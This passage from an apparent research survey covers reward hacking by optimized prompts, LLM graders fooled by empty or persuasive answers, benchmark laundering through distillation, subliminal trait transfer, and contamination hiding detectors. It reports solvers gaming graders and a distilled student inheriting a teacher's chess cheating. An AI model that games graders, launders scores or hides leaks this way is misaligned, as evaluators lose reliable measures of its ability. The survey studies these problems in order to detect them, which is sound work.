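| Prompt | True reward | Hacking rate |
|---|---|---|
| Optimized | 0.39 | 47% |
| Edited, with a description of the hack | 0.49 | 25% |
| Edited, with only a general definition of hacking | 0.41 | 43% |

We can again use the hacking rate to separate the two halves of the true reward. The score for self-criticism rose from 0.53 to 0.75, while the score for the chains alone fell slightly, from about 0.25 to 0.23. The edit restored much of the missing criticism without making the chains much worse.

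Given only a general definition, the editor left in instructions such as "Do NOT include critique" because it hadn't been told that every user would ask for critique. On the other two tasks, the general definition worked about as well as the specific one.

Even the specific edits could leave a different exploit in place. One edited Word Chain prompt still recommends linking AIRCRAFT to COMPLETION through THE, based on the phrases "The aircraft" and "The completion". These plainly don't qualify, since the task asks for set phrases whose meanings can't be fully derived from their words. But the prompt describes such phrases as "acceptable and high-scoring", and the editor was told to remove only the suppression of self-criticism. Removing the commentary prevents it from persuading the grader but doesn't correct the grader's standards. The true reward may therefore miss this exploit too, because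 it relies on the same grader to judge the chains.

### Hacks that the prompt doesn't state

Some edited prompts still caused hacks, though fewer than before. In one case, the remaining text described the solver as a "logic engine designed to interact with a grading script", and the solver copied the answer from the made-up checking program more often. In another, an instruction to use jargon such as "Quantum" and "RFID" led the solver to support delusions with pseudoscience.

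Biddulph and Carroll think a careful reader would notice such remnants. This seems likely for the jargon, but less so for an example from an earlier version of Word Chain, where the search sometimes combined a demand that the solver never use a weak link with a demand that its chain always be three words long. Each sounds like a reasonable demand for quality, but often no strong three-word chain exists. The solver then typically used a weak link without saying it was weak.

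A prompt also doesn't need to mention what the solver already does. In that earlier version, the user's message asked for a critical assessment without requiring a list of flaws, and the solver rarely criticised itself under any system prompt, so the optimized prompts didn't need to suppress criticism. The gap between the rewards can be large even when the prompt shows no trace of a hack, and only measuring the gap without the prefix reveals that it already existed.

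Prompts may also miss hacks that reinforcement learning finds. Reinforcement learning reached a higher proxy reward than any prompt on two of the three tasks, although it needed roughly 20 to 160 times as many solver responses. Showing the writer some responses from a trained model narrowed the gap on Word Chain, raising the proxy reward by 0.18, but had no clear effect on the other two tasks.

### Weaknesses of model graders

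Researchers have found a flaw like Word Chain's in many model graders, which give too much credit for how an answer sounds. *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (2024) showed that a model can get top scores on popular model-graded benchmarks by giving every question the same irrelevant response. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) found that many graders accept nearly empty responses, even when they have the right answer to compare against. They discovered this when a training run collapsed and the model began to write only the opening of a solution.

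A prefix could exploit the same weakness by making the solver sound as though it were reasoning carefully. Graders varied greatly in how often they accepted empty responses, and larger models weren't reliably harder to fool. Zhao and colleagues retrained two graders with 20,000 added examples of solutions cut off after the first sentence and labelled as wrong. The retrained graders rejected nearly all the empty responses, including kinds that weren't in the added examples, and remained accurate on ordinary answers.

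Newer graders are generally better, but not always. *Assessing Rule Adherence of LLM Adjudicators in Call of Cthulhu TRPG* (2026) tested 22 models as referees in a role-playing game where players used persuasive language to try to avoid a required dice roll. The referees wrongly waived the roll in about 9% of cases on average, and newer releases within a model family weren't consistently harder to persuade.

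In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a solver to answer medical and science questions, rewarding it through a grader that checked each answer against a list of criteria. At regular intervals, they counted how many of the criteria the grader had newly marked as met were unanimously rejected by a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. The study had no separate writer, but a writer rewarded through the same grader would have the same errors to exploit.

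With GPT-4o-mini as the grader, this share rose from 39% to 65% on the medical questions. With the stronger GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 21%. Both graders made the same kinds of mistake in similar proportions, such as accepting an answer that met only half of a two-part criterion. Results on a separate medical benchmark support the panel's judgment. Under the weak grader, the solver's score on that benchmark peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450. Under the strong grader, the score kept rising.

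### Grading the same answers again

These results suggest a simple test for a prefix. Researchers can save the solver's answers with and without the prefix and have a second grader mark both sets. If the gain is 20 points under the first grader but 5 under the second, most of the improvement probably comes from something only the first grader rewards.

The second grader can be more or less strict than the first, but it needs to make different mistakes. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) points out about a similar comparison that a fixed bias in either grader shifts its scores by a constant, so it can't make the two diverge. A panel of models from several companies offers less protection than its size suggests, because the models share many mistakes. One study in the survey by Gupta and Joshi found that the errors of nine leading model graders overlap so much that together they amount to about two independent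 votes.

The graders' instructions should also differ. With the stronger grader, Mahmoud and colleagues found that judges using the list of criteria preferred the trained solver, while judges comparing answers without the list preferred the original. Training had made the answers more complete, which the criteria rewarded, but also less accurate and less concise, which any grader using the same list would have missed.

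Another approach is to change what the grader sees. Removing the commentary, as in Word Chain, works when the answer can be graded on its own. When the reasoning itself needs grading, another model can reword it first. Gupta and Joshi describe a solver trained against a model that graded its reasoning step by step, and 43% of its gain in reward disappeared when its responses were rephrased. As with a reworded prefix, some loss is normal, so the answers written without the prefix should be reworded too. Zhao and colleagues found that graders accepted far fewer empty responses when they saw the reference answer and the response but not the question.

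### Answers checked by program

When a task has a definite answer, a program can compare the model's answer with the reference and ignore everything else. The rule-based maths checkers in Gupta and Joshi's survey are very hard to fool, since at least 99% of the answers they accept are right. Their usual mistake is rejecting right answers, which happens in 7% to 14% of cases, often because of notation. One audit rewrote a set of correct answers in equivalent forms and found that four versions of common checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of them.

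If a checker accepts 1/2 but rejects 0.5, a prefix can raise the score just by making the solver write 1/2 where it would have written 0.5. This is steering, because the solver's maths hasn't improved. A second checker that accepts more forms would show a smaller gain.

Programs also check only what someone has specified. An automated attacker found a patch that was known to be wrong but passed the tests for 28.5% of a sample of software repair tasks from SWE-bench Verified. A proof checker can certify that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the statement captures the intended problem. In Hinted MMLU, a program compares the answer letters without error, but half of the answer key is wrong.

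The code around a grader can fail too. Wahi describes an early run in which a search meant to bring a model's software ratings closer to human ones replaced the model's entire scoring guide with a placeholder. The model stopped producing usable ratings, and the evaluation program filled in a 3 out of 5 for each missing one. Because 3 was close to the typical human rating, the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, and the search selected the broken prompt. Wahi's later system rejects any prompt that fails mechanical checks for this kind of failure, even if a model grader approves it.

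That system also includes test cases whose reference answers no honest analysis would produce, so passing one is a warning that the agent may have cheated. The idea came from a faulty case in a set of 47 contract reviews, where passing required flagging an ordinary full stop as a serious violation. Agents that passed all 47 had read the expected answers from stored files. Without access to files, the same system passed 68.1%.

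## Information that passes through training data

When the solver trains on the writer's text, it can store information from the text in its weights, where it remains after the text is removed. Pruthi and colleagues tested explanations by removing them, which exposes answers that help the solver only while it can see the text, but not test answers it has memorised or biases it has absorbed from the data. A person reading the data couldn't detect some of these either.

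Researchers in this area call the writer a teacher and the solver a student, and they call training one model on another's outputs distillation.

### Ten images in place of sixty thousand

In *Dataset Distillation*, Wang, Torralba and colleagues (2018) optimized training data directly, without a writer model. They adjusted a few synthetic images until a network trained on them did well on real ones. Ten synthetic images, one per digit, replaced the 60,000 training images of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. After a few training steps, the network performed nearly as well as one trained on the full set, provided it started from the fixed weights they had used to make the images.

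A small invented solver shows how a single training example can pass on a whole rule. The solver predicts a number from two inputs, a and b, as w₁a + w₂b, and should learn the rule 3a − b. In each training step, it adds (label − prediction) × (a, b) to its weights. Suppose the weights start at (0, 0) and the only example is (3, −1) with the label 1. The prediction is 0, so the solver adds (3, −1) to its weights and has the right rule after one step. The label is wrong, however, because the rule gives 10 for those inputs. A solver that starts at (1, 1) predicts 2, subtracts (3, −1) and ends at (−2, 2), further from the rule than before. The example works only because it was calculated for weights that start at (0, 0).

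Later methods make the dependence on one network explicit. In *Dataset Distillation by Matching Training Trajectories*, Cazenavette, Wang and colleagues (2022) recorded the weights that networks pass through while training on real images, then adjusted the synthetic images so that a network training on them would reach similar weights. A network with different layers has different weights, so this objective doesn't directly reward images for helping such a network, though the network can still benefit from whatever the images show about the classes in general. According to *A Survey on Dataset Distillation* (2023), it is still hard to make a small dataset that works regardless of the learning algorithm.

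### What a soft label carries

A hard label gives a single class, while a soft label gives a probability for every class. An image of an untidy 7 might get 0.80 for 7, 0.15 for 1 and a little for each other digit, so the student also learns which other digits the image resembles.

Qin and colleagues found in *A Label is Worth a Thousand Images in Dataset Distillation* (2024) that soft labels account for much of the benefit of distilled datasets. Earlier work had also obtained satisfactory results by optimizing only the labels and leaving the images unchanged, according to the 2023 review *Dataset Distillation*, which shares its title with the 2018 paper.

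The teacher produces a score z for each class, called a logit, and a setting called the temperature, τ, determines how much of the detail in these scores shows up in the probabilities:

probability of class k = exp(z_k / τ) / sum over all classes j of exp(z_j / τ)

With scores of 10, 5 and 0, a temperature of 1 gives probabilities of about 0.993, 0.007 and 0.00005, which is nearly a hard label. A temperature of 10 gives 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19.

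### Labels the student never saw

Behrens and Zdeborová (2025), in *Dataset Distillation for Memorized Data*, asked whether soft labels also pass on facts that a teacher has merely memorised. They made 6,000 sequences of three random numbers and assigned each to one of 1,000 classes at random, so that no rule connected a sequence to its class. A GPT-2 model, the teacher, memorised the list. Students of the same design then trained on the teacher's soft labels for part of the list, at a temperature of 20. Students trained on 20%, 50% and 80% of the sequences correctly classified 21.3%, 52.4% and 65.2% of the remaining ones, compared with 0.1% expected from guessing.

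Their simplest model shows how this can happen. It has two classes, and its logit is a weighted sum of 1,600 inputs. Each logit the student sees gives it one linear equation in the teacher's 1,600 weights, so 1,600 independent equations determine all of them. A teacher of this size can memorise about 3,100 random labels. When the teacher had memorised about 2,000 and the student saw the logits for 80% of them, the student correctly predicted at least 99% of the other 400 or so labels. A hard label shows only whether the logit is above or below zero, so many settings of the weights remain possible.

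Information about a class can leak to the student even when its training data contains no examples of that class. In a small network, the student kept some ability to recognise a class after all examples of it were removed from training. Deleting that class's entries from the soft labels of the other examples reduced this ability far more than removing the examples did.

Another experiment distinguished memorisation from insight using addition modulo 113, in which sums wrap around like hours on a clock. The researchers trained the teacher on 30% of all possible sums and stopped before it found the general rule. With labels softened at a temperature of 10, students that saw enough of the teacher's sums got all its other memorised sums right, but did no better than the teacher on sums outside its training set. At a temperature of 0.1, where the labels are almost hard, some students found the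 rule and outperformed the teacher. Soft labels from a teacher that has not learned the rule can therefore pass on its memorised answers and keep the student from learning anything more general.

These tasks are artificial and most of the networks are very small, so the percentages are weak evidence of how much information would leak in practice. But the students' success on random labels can only come from what the teacher memorized.

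### Laundering a benchmark score

If the memorised labels are the answers to a benchmark, the leak produces a false gain. Mansurov, Sakip and Aji (2024), in *Data Laundering*, trained a teacher on the test questions and answers of GPQA Diamond or MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of a general knowledge test. The teacher then scored the answer options in a different dataset, either MedMCQA (medical exam questions) or RACE (reading comprehension). A student trained on that second dataset to minimise

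(1 − α) × error on the dataset's own answers + α × distance from the teacher's scores

and finally took the benchmark, whose questions it had never seen. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for two small, old language models, each cut down to two layers.

| Student | Training | GPQA Diamond | MMLU-Redux |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | No teacher | 25.8 | 25.3 |
| BERT | Contaminated teacher, MedMCQA | 73.9 | 62.3 |
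| BERT | Contaminated teacher, RACE | 69.2 | 47.1 |
| GPT-2 | No teacher | 26.8 | 25.1 |
| GPT-2 | Contaminated teacher, MedMCQA | 43.0 | 33.2 |
| GPT-2 | Contaminated teacher, RACE | 35.4 | 32.5 |

Both models only guessed among four options when they had no teacher. With a teacher, the two-layer BERT came close to the 77.3% scored by OpenAI's o1, a leading reasoning model at the time.

The gain came from the teacher's scores, not the medical questions. With α at 0, the student learned only from MedMCQA's own answers and scored 25.8% on GPQA. Giving the teacher's scores a weight of 0.1 raised this to 48.5%. The student still scored 49.0% when Mansurov and colleagues replaced every question and answer option in MedMCQA with random characters, but only 28.7% when they replaced all the text with the letter "a". They count the 28.7% as a further transfer of knowledge, but it is only about six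 more correct answers out of 198 than the student gets without a teacher, which could easily be chance.

The gain also persists through repeated distillation. When each student became the teacher of the next and α was 1, BERT's score fell only from 74.7% to 72.2% over five generations. Someone could therefore accidentally inflate a score by using a teacher whose own teacher had trained on the test. Searching the student's training data for test questions would find nothing, so contamination checks have to cover the training data of every model in the chain.

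Every student in these experiments had a teacher from its own model family. A two-layer BERT also learned more from a two-layer teacher than from a twelve-layer one. With the twelve-layer teacher, it reached only 59.4% on GPQA. The experiments therefore don't show how much information would pass between unrelated models.

### A fondness for cats in lists of numbers

Data laundering gives the student the teacher's full scores. Cloud, Le and colleagues reported in 2025 that sampled text can be enough, even when it has nothing to do with what the student picks up. They called this subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the procedure as follows:

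1. Instruct the teacher, in its system prompt, to love cats and think about them all the time.
2. Ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers.
3. Discard every reply that contains anything besides three-digit numbers and separators, or has the wrong format.
4. Train a student, without the instruction about cats, on the remaining replies. Nief and colleagues use 10,000.
5. Ask the student for its favourite animal.

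A student that starts as a copy of the same model often names cats much more than before. The filter in step 3 lets no words through, so it is about as strict as a filter for meaning can be.

Cloud and colleagues found that the effect largely disappeared when the teacher and the student came from different base models. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) trained two students on the same million number sequences, generated by a Qwen model instructed to love cats. The student that started from the same Qwen model named cats in 57% to 80% of its answers, depending on the settings, while the Llama student named them in only a few percent.

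### Why a shared starting point matters

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem that accounts for this dependence, at least for small changes. In outline, suppose that the teacher and the student start with the same weights, θ₀, and that training moves the teacher's weights by a small amount Δ. Take any input, and let J be the matrix that describes how the outputs on that input change with the weights near θ₀. The teacher's output then differs from the student's by about JΔ. If the student takes a gradient step of size η to reduce the squared difference, its weights move by

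step = η JᵀJΔ

The overlap between this step and the teacher's own change is

Δ · step = η ‖JΔ‖²

A square is never negative, so imitating the teacher can't move the student in the direction opposite to Δ, whatever the input is about. If Δ came from a gradient step that improved the teacher on some task, the student's error on that task also falls or stays the same, as long as both steps are small.

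When the student and teacher start from different weights, most of the difference between their outputs is unrelated to Δ. Their matrices also differ, so the formula no longer contains a square, and the guarantee no longer holds.

The theorem guarantees that the student moves in the teacher's general direction, but not that all its answers improve, as the rule 3a − b illustrates. Suppose the teacher has moved from (0, 0) to (3, −1), and a student at (0, 0) learns only that the teacher answers 2 for the inputs (1, 1). Half a training step takes the student's weights to (1, 1). For the inputs (2, 0), its answer rises from 0 to 2, towards the teacher's 6. For (0, 1), it rises from 0 to 1, away from the teacher's −1.

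The same effect appears in image classifiers. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) analyses an experiment in which a teacher learns to recognise digits and also has extra, untrained outputs. A student with the same starting weights learns to match those extra outputs using only random noise as input. It then recognises digits much better than chance.

The square can also be zero, when the teacher's change doesn't affect its outputs on the inputs the student sees. In *Quantum Subliminal Learning*, Zhang and Chen (2026) trained networks on both digits and clothing, then taught the teacher to confuse trousers with sandals. The student matched only the teacher's digit outputs. Of the ordinary networks, convolutional ones passed on essentially none of the confusion, while a simpler, narrow one passed on about 41% of it. In their test with noise images, transfer weakened again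 once the teacher had moved too far from the shared start, where the approximation behind the theorem fails.

### What the follow-ups changed

Several groups tried to explain the effect in language models in 2026. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, traced most of it to a single direction in the model's activations. The instruction to love cats shifts the teacher's activations in this direction, and training on the numbers shifts the student's activations in nearly the same direction. When the researchers removed the shift from the teacher while it wrote its numbers, almost nothing transferred. The same direction generally means something else in another model, which would explain why it matters that the teacher and student share a base model. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) reports that adding random noise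 to the weights the two models share makes the transfer stronger. This suggests that the links between numbers and animals are largely accidents of a model's weights.

Nief and colleagues found the effect fragile. When they used LoRA, which trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights unchanged, the effect depended heavily on the add-on's size. It disappeared when they trained all the model's weights. It also depended on the system prompt. In one setting, a student trained with Qwen's standard prompt mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers under that prompt, but in 12.9% with no system prompt.

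Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, showed that transfer requires neither LoRA nor a shared start. They found it in a small model, Pythia-160M, when training all its weights, and between models with different starting weights, training data, sizes and designs. With number sequences, though, transfer between different models was usually much weaker. When teacher and student were the same Pythia model, the student's preference for the animal exceeded that of every control in 97% of runs, and the typical increase among those runs was 35.3 percentage points. For Pythia models with different starting weights and a different order of training data, the figures were 19% and 0.8 points.

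In Tang and colleagues' main comparison, sharing a model gave no consistent advantage with soft labels. This may be partly because soft labels include the teacher's probabilities for animal names, even where no animal appears in the text. Removing those names from the training objective sharply reduced the transfer. They also cite two studies in which preferences passed between model families through ordinary prose after filters had removed explicit references.

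A skill is harder to tell apart from insight than an odd preference is. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen model to count how often a letter occurs in a list of words, which raised its accuracy from 27.3% to 95.2%. This teacher then answered 11,000 general instructions, and the researchers removed everything related to counting letters or spelling. A student that started as the original model and trained on these answers reached 59.8% on new examples of the counting task. In a similar comparison, a control student trained on the original model's answers to the same instructions stayed at 26.6%.

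A second skill passed only through soft labels. The teacher had learned to predict the outputs of a small random network, a function that could not have appeared in any model's earlier training. When a student was trained to match the teacher's probabilities on unrelated word lists and answers, its predictions explained 38% of the variation in those outputs, compared with 92% for the teacher's. The predictions of a student trained on the sampled words explained none of it, although that student did learn the task's format of answering with four whole numbers.

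Bad habits can spread the same way. In one experiment, the teacher model cheated at chess by tampering with the game. Students trained to match its probabilities on lists of numbers tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model. A writer that has learned to exploit a grader might pass this tendency on through explanations that never mention it.

### Four tests for a gain that stays

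These results suggest four ways to test a student that has improved after training on a writer's text. Researchers can repeat the training with a student from a different base model, replace soft labels with the teacher's top choices or sampled text, have another model rewrite the text, or test the student on new problems. The table gives the expected results for the student's gain.

| Source of the gain | Different base model | Hard labels | Rewritten text | New problems |
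|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test answers stated in the text | Kept | Kept | Kept | Lost |
| Memorised answers in soft labels | May be kept | Mostly lost | Lost if the soft labels go too | Lost |
| A skill passed on subliminally | Mostly lost | Sometimes kept | Mostly lost | Kept |
| A method explained in the text | Kept | Kept | Kept | Kept |

One test for a subliminal effect is to give the teacher's answers to a student with a different base model. When Dubiński and colleagues gave the letter-counting teacher's answers to Nemotron, a model from another developer, it scored 9.5%, compared with 9.3% for its control. Nemotron reached 80.9% when they trained it directly on letter counting, so it was able to learn the task. This test misses preferences that cross model families through prose or soft labels, as well as any answer stated in the text. The explanations that Cetin and colleagues collected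 from their small writer also helped a much larger student, which makes a purely subliminal effect less likely there.

**Hard labels.** A sampled word is a noisy version of a soft label, and with enough samples the noise averages out. In another experiment by Dubiński and colleagues, the teacher almost always answered in French when a prompt contained a woman's name. Students that matched its probabilities on lists of numbers answered in French on 23.5% of such prompts on average. A student trained on sampled numbers reached 17.0% at best, with a training set 50 times as large. A negative result with hard labels may therefore only mean that the dataset was too small. Mansurov and colleagues didn't test hard labels from the teacher, because setting α to 0 removes the teacher's choices altogether.

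According to *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), the transfer of traits from teacher to student depends on a few positions in the text where teachers with different traits would choose different words. Leaving those positions out of training mostly prevents the transfer, so rewriting the text should also disrupt it. But Blank and colleagues also found subliminal learning when the teacher's task was to paraphrase text, so a rewriting model can introduce its own traits. The rewriting model should come from a different family than the student and should not have trained on the test.

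Rewriting also preserves the choice of content. When Tang and colleagues replaced a teacher's numbers with random ones that appeared equally often, 40% to 92% of the transfer remained in Pythia models, but only 5% to 36% remained in OLMo models.

New problems can expose smuggled answers. If someone wrote new science questions after the laundering was complete, the two-layer BERT's accuracy would presumably fall back to chance. The students that had learned modular addition from a memorising teacher likewise failed on new sums. The test does not detect skills passed on subliminally, because those carry over to new problems. The letter-counting teacher had trained only on counts from 0 to 10, yet its student was right 11.1% of the time on counts from 11 to 15, compared with 0.1% for the original model.

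A gain that passes all four tests could still come from a general habit, such as working at greater length. The letter-counting experiment suggests a further check, in which the writer answers unrelated instructions and a new student trains on those answers. If that student improves at the original task nearly as much as one trained on the explanations, the explanations probably taught little about the task.

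## When the test itself has leaked

A test on new problems works only if the problems are new to both models. Many popular tests are on the web with their answers, and developers train models on much of the web. A leaked test can produce a false gain in two ways.

A contaminated writer has memorised answers and can pass them on even when it isn't given them. The tutor that Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues trained works without a reference solution, but it is built on a Qwen2.5 model, and models in that family can recite many well-known maths problems. As with any leak, the gain remains when the solver is replaced with a different one.

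If the solver has trained on the test, the answer is already in its weights, and the prefix only has to trigger recall. The prefix itself may contain no useful information, so a leak filter would have nothing to detect. The gain from recall should disappear on a solver that hasn't memorised the test.

A prefix without content can raise a score. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) replaced the usual prompt of Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a paragraph of "Lorem ipsum" placeholder text. Accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 49.4% to 68.8%, higher than with any of the four sensible prompts they tried. The share of responses with a readable answer rose only from 78.9% to 84.1%, so better formatting can't easily explain the whole gain. Other meaningless texts didn't always help.

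This could be recall, or it could be steering away from a prompt that suits the model badly. The same doubt applies to Prefix-RL's MATH-500 gains with a Qwen solver. Resolving it requires a test for memorization.

### Completing a truncated question

In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) showed models only the beginning of each test question and let them continue. One MATH-500 question begins "For how many positive integers n > 1 is". Qwen2.5-7B supplied the rest word for word, a condition about 2²⁴ being a perfect power, and then correctly answered 7. Llama-3.1-8B made up a different question.

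The table gives the percentage of questions that each model completed exactly after seeing the first 60%.

| Test | Questions | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 500 | 54.6 | 21.2 | 3.8 |
| AMC | 83 | 42.2 | 33.7 | 0 |
| AIME 2024 | 30 | 20.0 | 13.3 | 0 |
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Minerva Math | 272 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

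Qwen2.5-Math-7B also correctly answered 53.6% of the truncated MATH-500 questions, compared with 2.4% for Llama. On LiveMathBench, which is newer than the Qwen2.5 models, Qwen answered 2.0% correctly and Llama 1.0%.

Both comparisons are necessary. If Qwen were just good at guessing how maths questions end, it would also complete some of the newer ones. If MATH-500 questions were easy to guess, Llama would complete more of them. Guessing becomes easier when less of the question is missing, and Llama completes 17.8% of MATH-500 when it sees 80% of each question.

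A high completion rate is strong evidence of memorization, but a low one is only weak evidence against it, because a model that trained on a reworded or translated question may know the answer without being able to recite the original.

The same method can test a prefix. An experimenter gives the solver truncated questions with and without the prefix and counts the right answers. A solver can rarely work out the answer to a question it hasn't fully seen, so a higher count with the prefix suggests that it is recalling answers. Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, before and after training that gave the model no useful feedback. Among questions that the model got wrong before training and right afterwards, it became better at completing those from MATH-500, but not noticeably better at completing those from LiveMathBench. To test a suspect writer,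 the experimenter can truncate the questions it sees and check whether its hints still contain the answers.

### Rewards that carry no information

Shao and colleagues found the placeholder text while studying a stranger result, which was that a model's maths scores rose even when its rewards were uninformative. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on maths problems with GRPO, but replaced the reward for correct answers with less and less informative ones. The table shows how much each reward raised MATH-500 accuracy from the initial 49.4%.

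| What earned the reward | Gain (points) |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The model's most common answer before training | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Any answer in a box | 13.8 |

The random and wrong-answer rewards rarely helped Llama and OLMo2 models and often made them worse. Each of these rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on AIME 2024 by 10.2 points. On AIME 2025, whose questions are newer than the model, rewards other than the one for correct answers changed its score by −0.4 to +4.5 points.

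If rewarding a model by coin toss can add 21 points to its score, a prefix that adds 10 points on the same model and test may not have taught it anything either. Researchers disagree about where the 21 points come from.

Wu and colleagues attribute them mainly to contamination. They generated arithmetic problems that no model could have seen, such as long expressions with fractions and cubes, and repeated the training. Correct rewards improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B steadily, while random rewards gave unstable results and no reliable gain. But besides contamination, the two experiments also differ in their reward. Because the answers to the new problems are long decimals, the researchers replaced the right-or-wrong reward with one that gives partial credit for close answers.

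Yan and colleagues looked for signs of recall inside the model. As training with wrong rewards continued, Qwen2.5-Math-7B assigned higher probability to the MATH-500 answers but lower probability to the full text of question and answer. Llama assigned lower probability to both. Yan and colleagues could also raise or lower the score on leaked tests by adjusting the strength of certain units in the middle layers. But they counted every question that went from wrong to right as leaked, and steering would also turn wrong answers right. One of the two tests they treated as contaminated was Minerva Math, although Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete only 0.4% of it in the experiment by Wu and colleagues.

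Shao and colleagues instead emphasise the model's habit of writing code. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python in 65% of its answers, though it could not run the code. Answers with code were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the rest. Training with uninformative rewards raised the share with code to around 90% or more. A prefix can produce much of this effect. Making each answer begin with "Let's solve this using Python." raised Qwen's accuracy by 15 points but lowered that of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by 21.6 points.

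In the 2026 version of their paper, Shao and colleagues attribute random rewards' strengthening of habits to clipping, a part of GRPO that limits how much a token's probability can change in one round of training. Suppose the limit is a rise of 20%. A token with a probability of 0.5 reaches it at 0.6. A token at 0.85 would reach it at 1.02, but a probability can't exceed 1, so the limit never restricts that token's rise. Random rewards push every token up and down equally often, but the limit leaves a net push towards whatever was already likely, which could be a habit or a memorised answer.

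Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, dispute this. In their runs, clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens, and accuracy often rose when they switched it off. Shao and colleagues had found no average gain without clipping, though single runs varied widely. Chen and colleagues argue that strong models benefit because most of their answers are right, so random rewards do less damage. As evidence, they cite a Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, whose accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 65.6% to 76.6%. But they report that both the original Llama and DeepSeek-R1 show contamination on MATH-500, so this result can't rule out contamination.

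Oertell, Zhan and colleagues found that GRPO with random rewards improved a Qwen model with one random seed and made it worse with another. Two training methods without GRPO's bias left the score roughly unchanged. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu found that in most of the seven papers they examined, including the one by Shao and colleagues, the reported score before training was well below what the same model achieves with standard prompts and settings. Some of the gain would then only make up for a poor set-up. Wu and colleagues likewise found that the official chat template considerably lowered the untrained Qwen model's score.

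The best evidence that leaked questions aren't the whole explanation comes from *Probe with Participation Trophies*, in which Mao, Yu and colleagues (October 2026) used random rewards to train successive versions of OLMo-2 on newly generated school-style arithmetic problems. The version from the end of general pretraining gained 4.3 points on average. A version from shortly into the next stage, which used more task-focused data, gained 26.8 points on average, and four of its eight runs rose from 13.5% to between 59.0% and 77.5%. The effect was erratic, and only three of the twelve versions from that stage gained more than 10 points on average.

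In another experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced the questions with random tokens and kept only the instruction to solve a maths problem. The best of 32 runs still rose from 20.5% to 68.5%. When they removed the instruction too, no score exceeded 23%. The model can't have recalled answers to questions it never saw, so training must have brought out something more general. Mao and colleagues accept that this could be something as shallow as a more reliable way of writing answers.

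Gupta and Joshi consider the question open, partly because the studies used different prompts, models and clipping settings. It is well established that Qwen2.5 models have memorised much of MATH-500, but not that this accounts for all 21 points. The dispute matters less when judging a prefix, because neither recall nor steering is insight.

### How often detectors miss a leak

Researchers with access to the training data can search it for word sequences that also occur in the test. Yang and colleagues showed in 2023 that this gives little protection. The search missed reworded and translated test questions, and a model with 13 billion parameters that trained on them matched GPT-4's scores. The search also misses answers passed on through a teacher's scores.

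Most developers don't publish their training data, so outsiders usually have to look for signs of a leak in the model's behaviour. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) tested ten methods for doing this in *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on ordinary data plus half the questions from six tests, with solutions from a stronger model. They then checked whether each method could tell these questions from the other half. Some methods measure only the probability the model assigns to its own responses, because models tend to be more confident on material they have seen. A stronger method, LiRA, also uses a reference model and assumes access to the kind of data used in training.

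AUROC, the usual measure of such detectors, is the chance that a randomly chosen leaked question gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen unseen one. Guessing gives 50%. The last column converts AUROC into the share of leaked questions a detector would catch if it wrongly flagged 5% of unseen ones, assuming both groups' scores follow bell curves of equal width.

| Detector | Model tested | AUROC | Leaked questions caught |
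|---|---|---|---|
| Response probability | After fine-tuning | 75.5% | 25% |
| Response probability | After further reinforcement learning | 61.3% | 11% |
| LiRA | After fine-tuning | 89.1% | 54% |
| LiRA | After further reinforcement learning | 80.1% | 33% |

The reinforcement learning used only clean questions, and it hid the leak without removing the benefit. The contaminated model still averaged 45.6% on the six tests, compared with 40.5% for a model trained the same way without the leaked questions. Clipping caused most of the concealment. Without clipping, the first detector's AUROC fell by 2.2 points instead of 14.2.

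Detection was even harder when Wang and colleagues took models that already reasoned well and fine-tuned them on the leaked questions as a final step. One such model gained almost 12 points, yet nearly all the detectors performed close to chance, including a version of the completion test, which had an AUROC between 50% and 57%. This kind of fine-tuning probably teaches a model to answer the questions without teaching it to recite them.

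Questions can also leak into reinforcement learning, where the model is given no solutions, only rewards for its own attempts. Tao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-training for Large Language Models*, found that existing detectors do little better than guessing in this case. Their method, Self-Critique, prompts the model for a solution, then shows it that solution and prompts it for a different one. It then compares the model's uncertainty at each token of the two answers. If the patterns are very similar, the model is probably stuck on a line of reasoning that training rewarded. Self-Critique improved detection by up to 30%. Leaks of this kind may do less harm, since Wang and colleagues found no significant score inflation from them in short training runs.

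*Structural Chain-of-Thought* (2026) uses CoDeC, a leak detector that itself measures gain. It compares each test question's log probability with and without other examples from the same test in front of it, and reports the share of questions that become less probable with them. The reasoning is that these examples help a model predict an unfamiliar question but disturb its recall of a memorised one.

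### Fresh questions and generated variants

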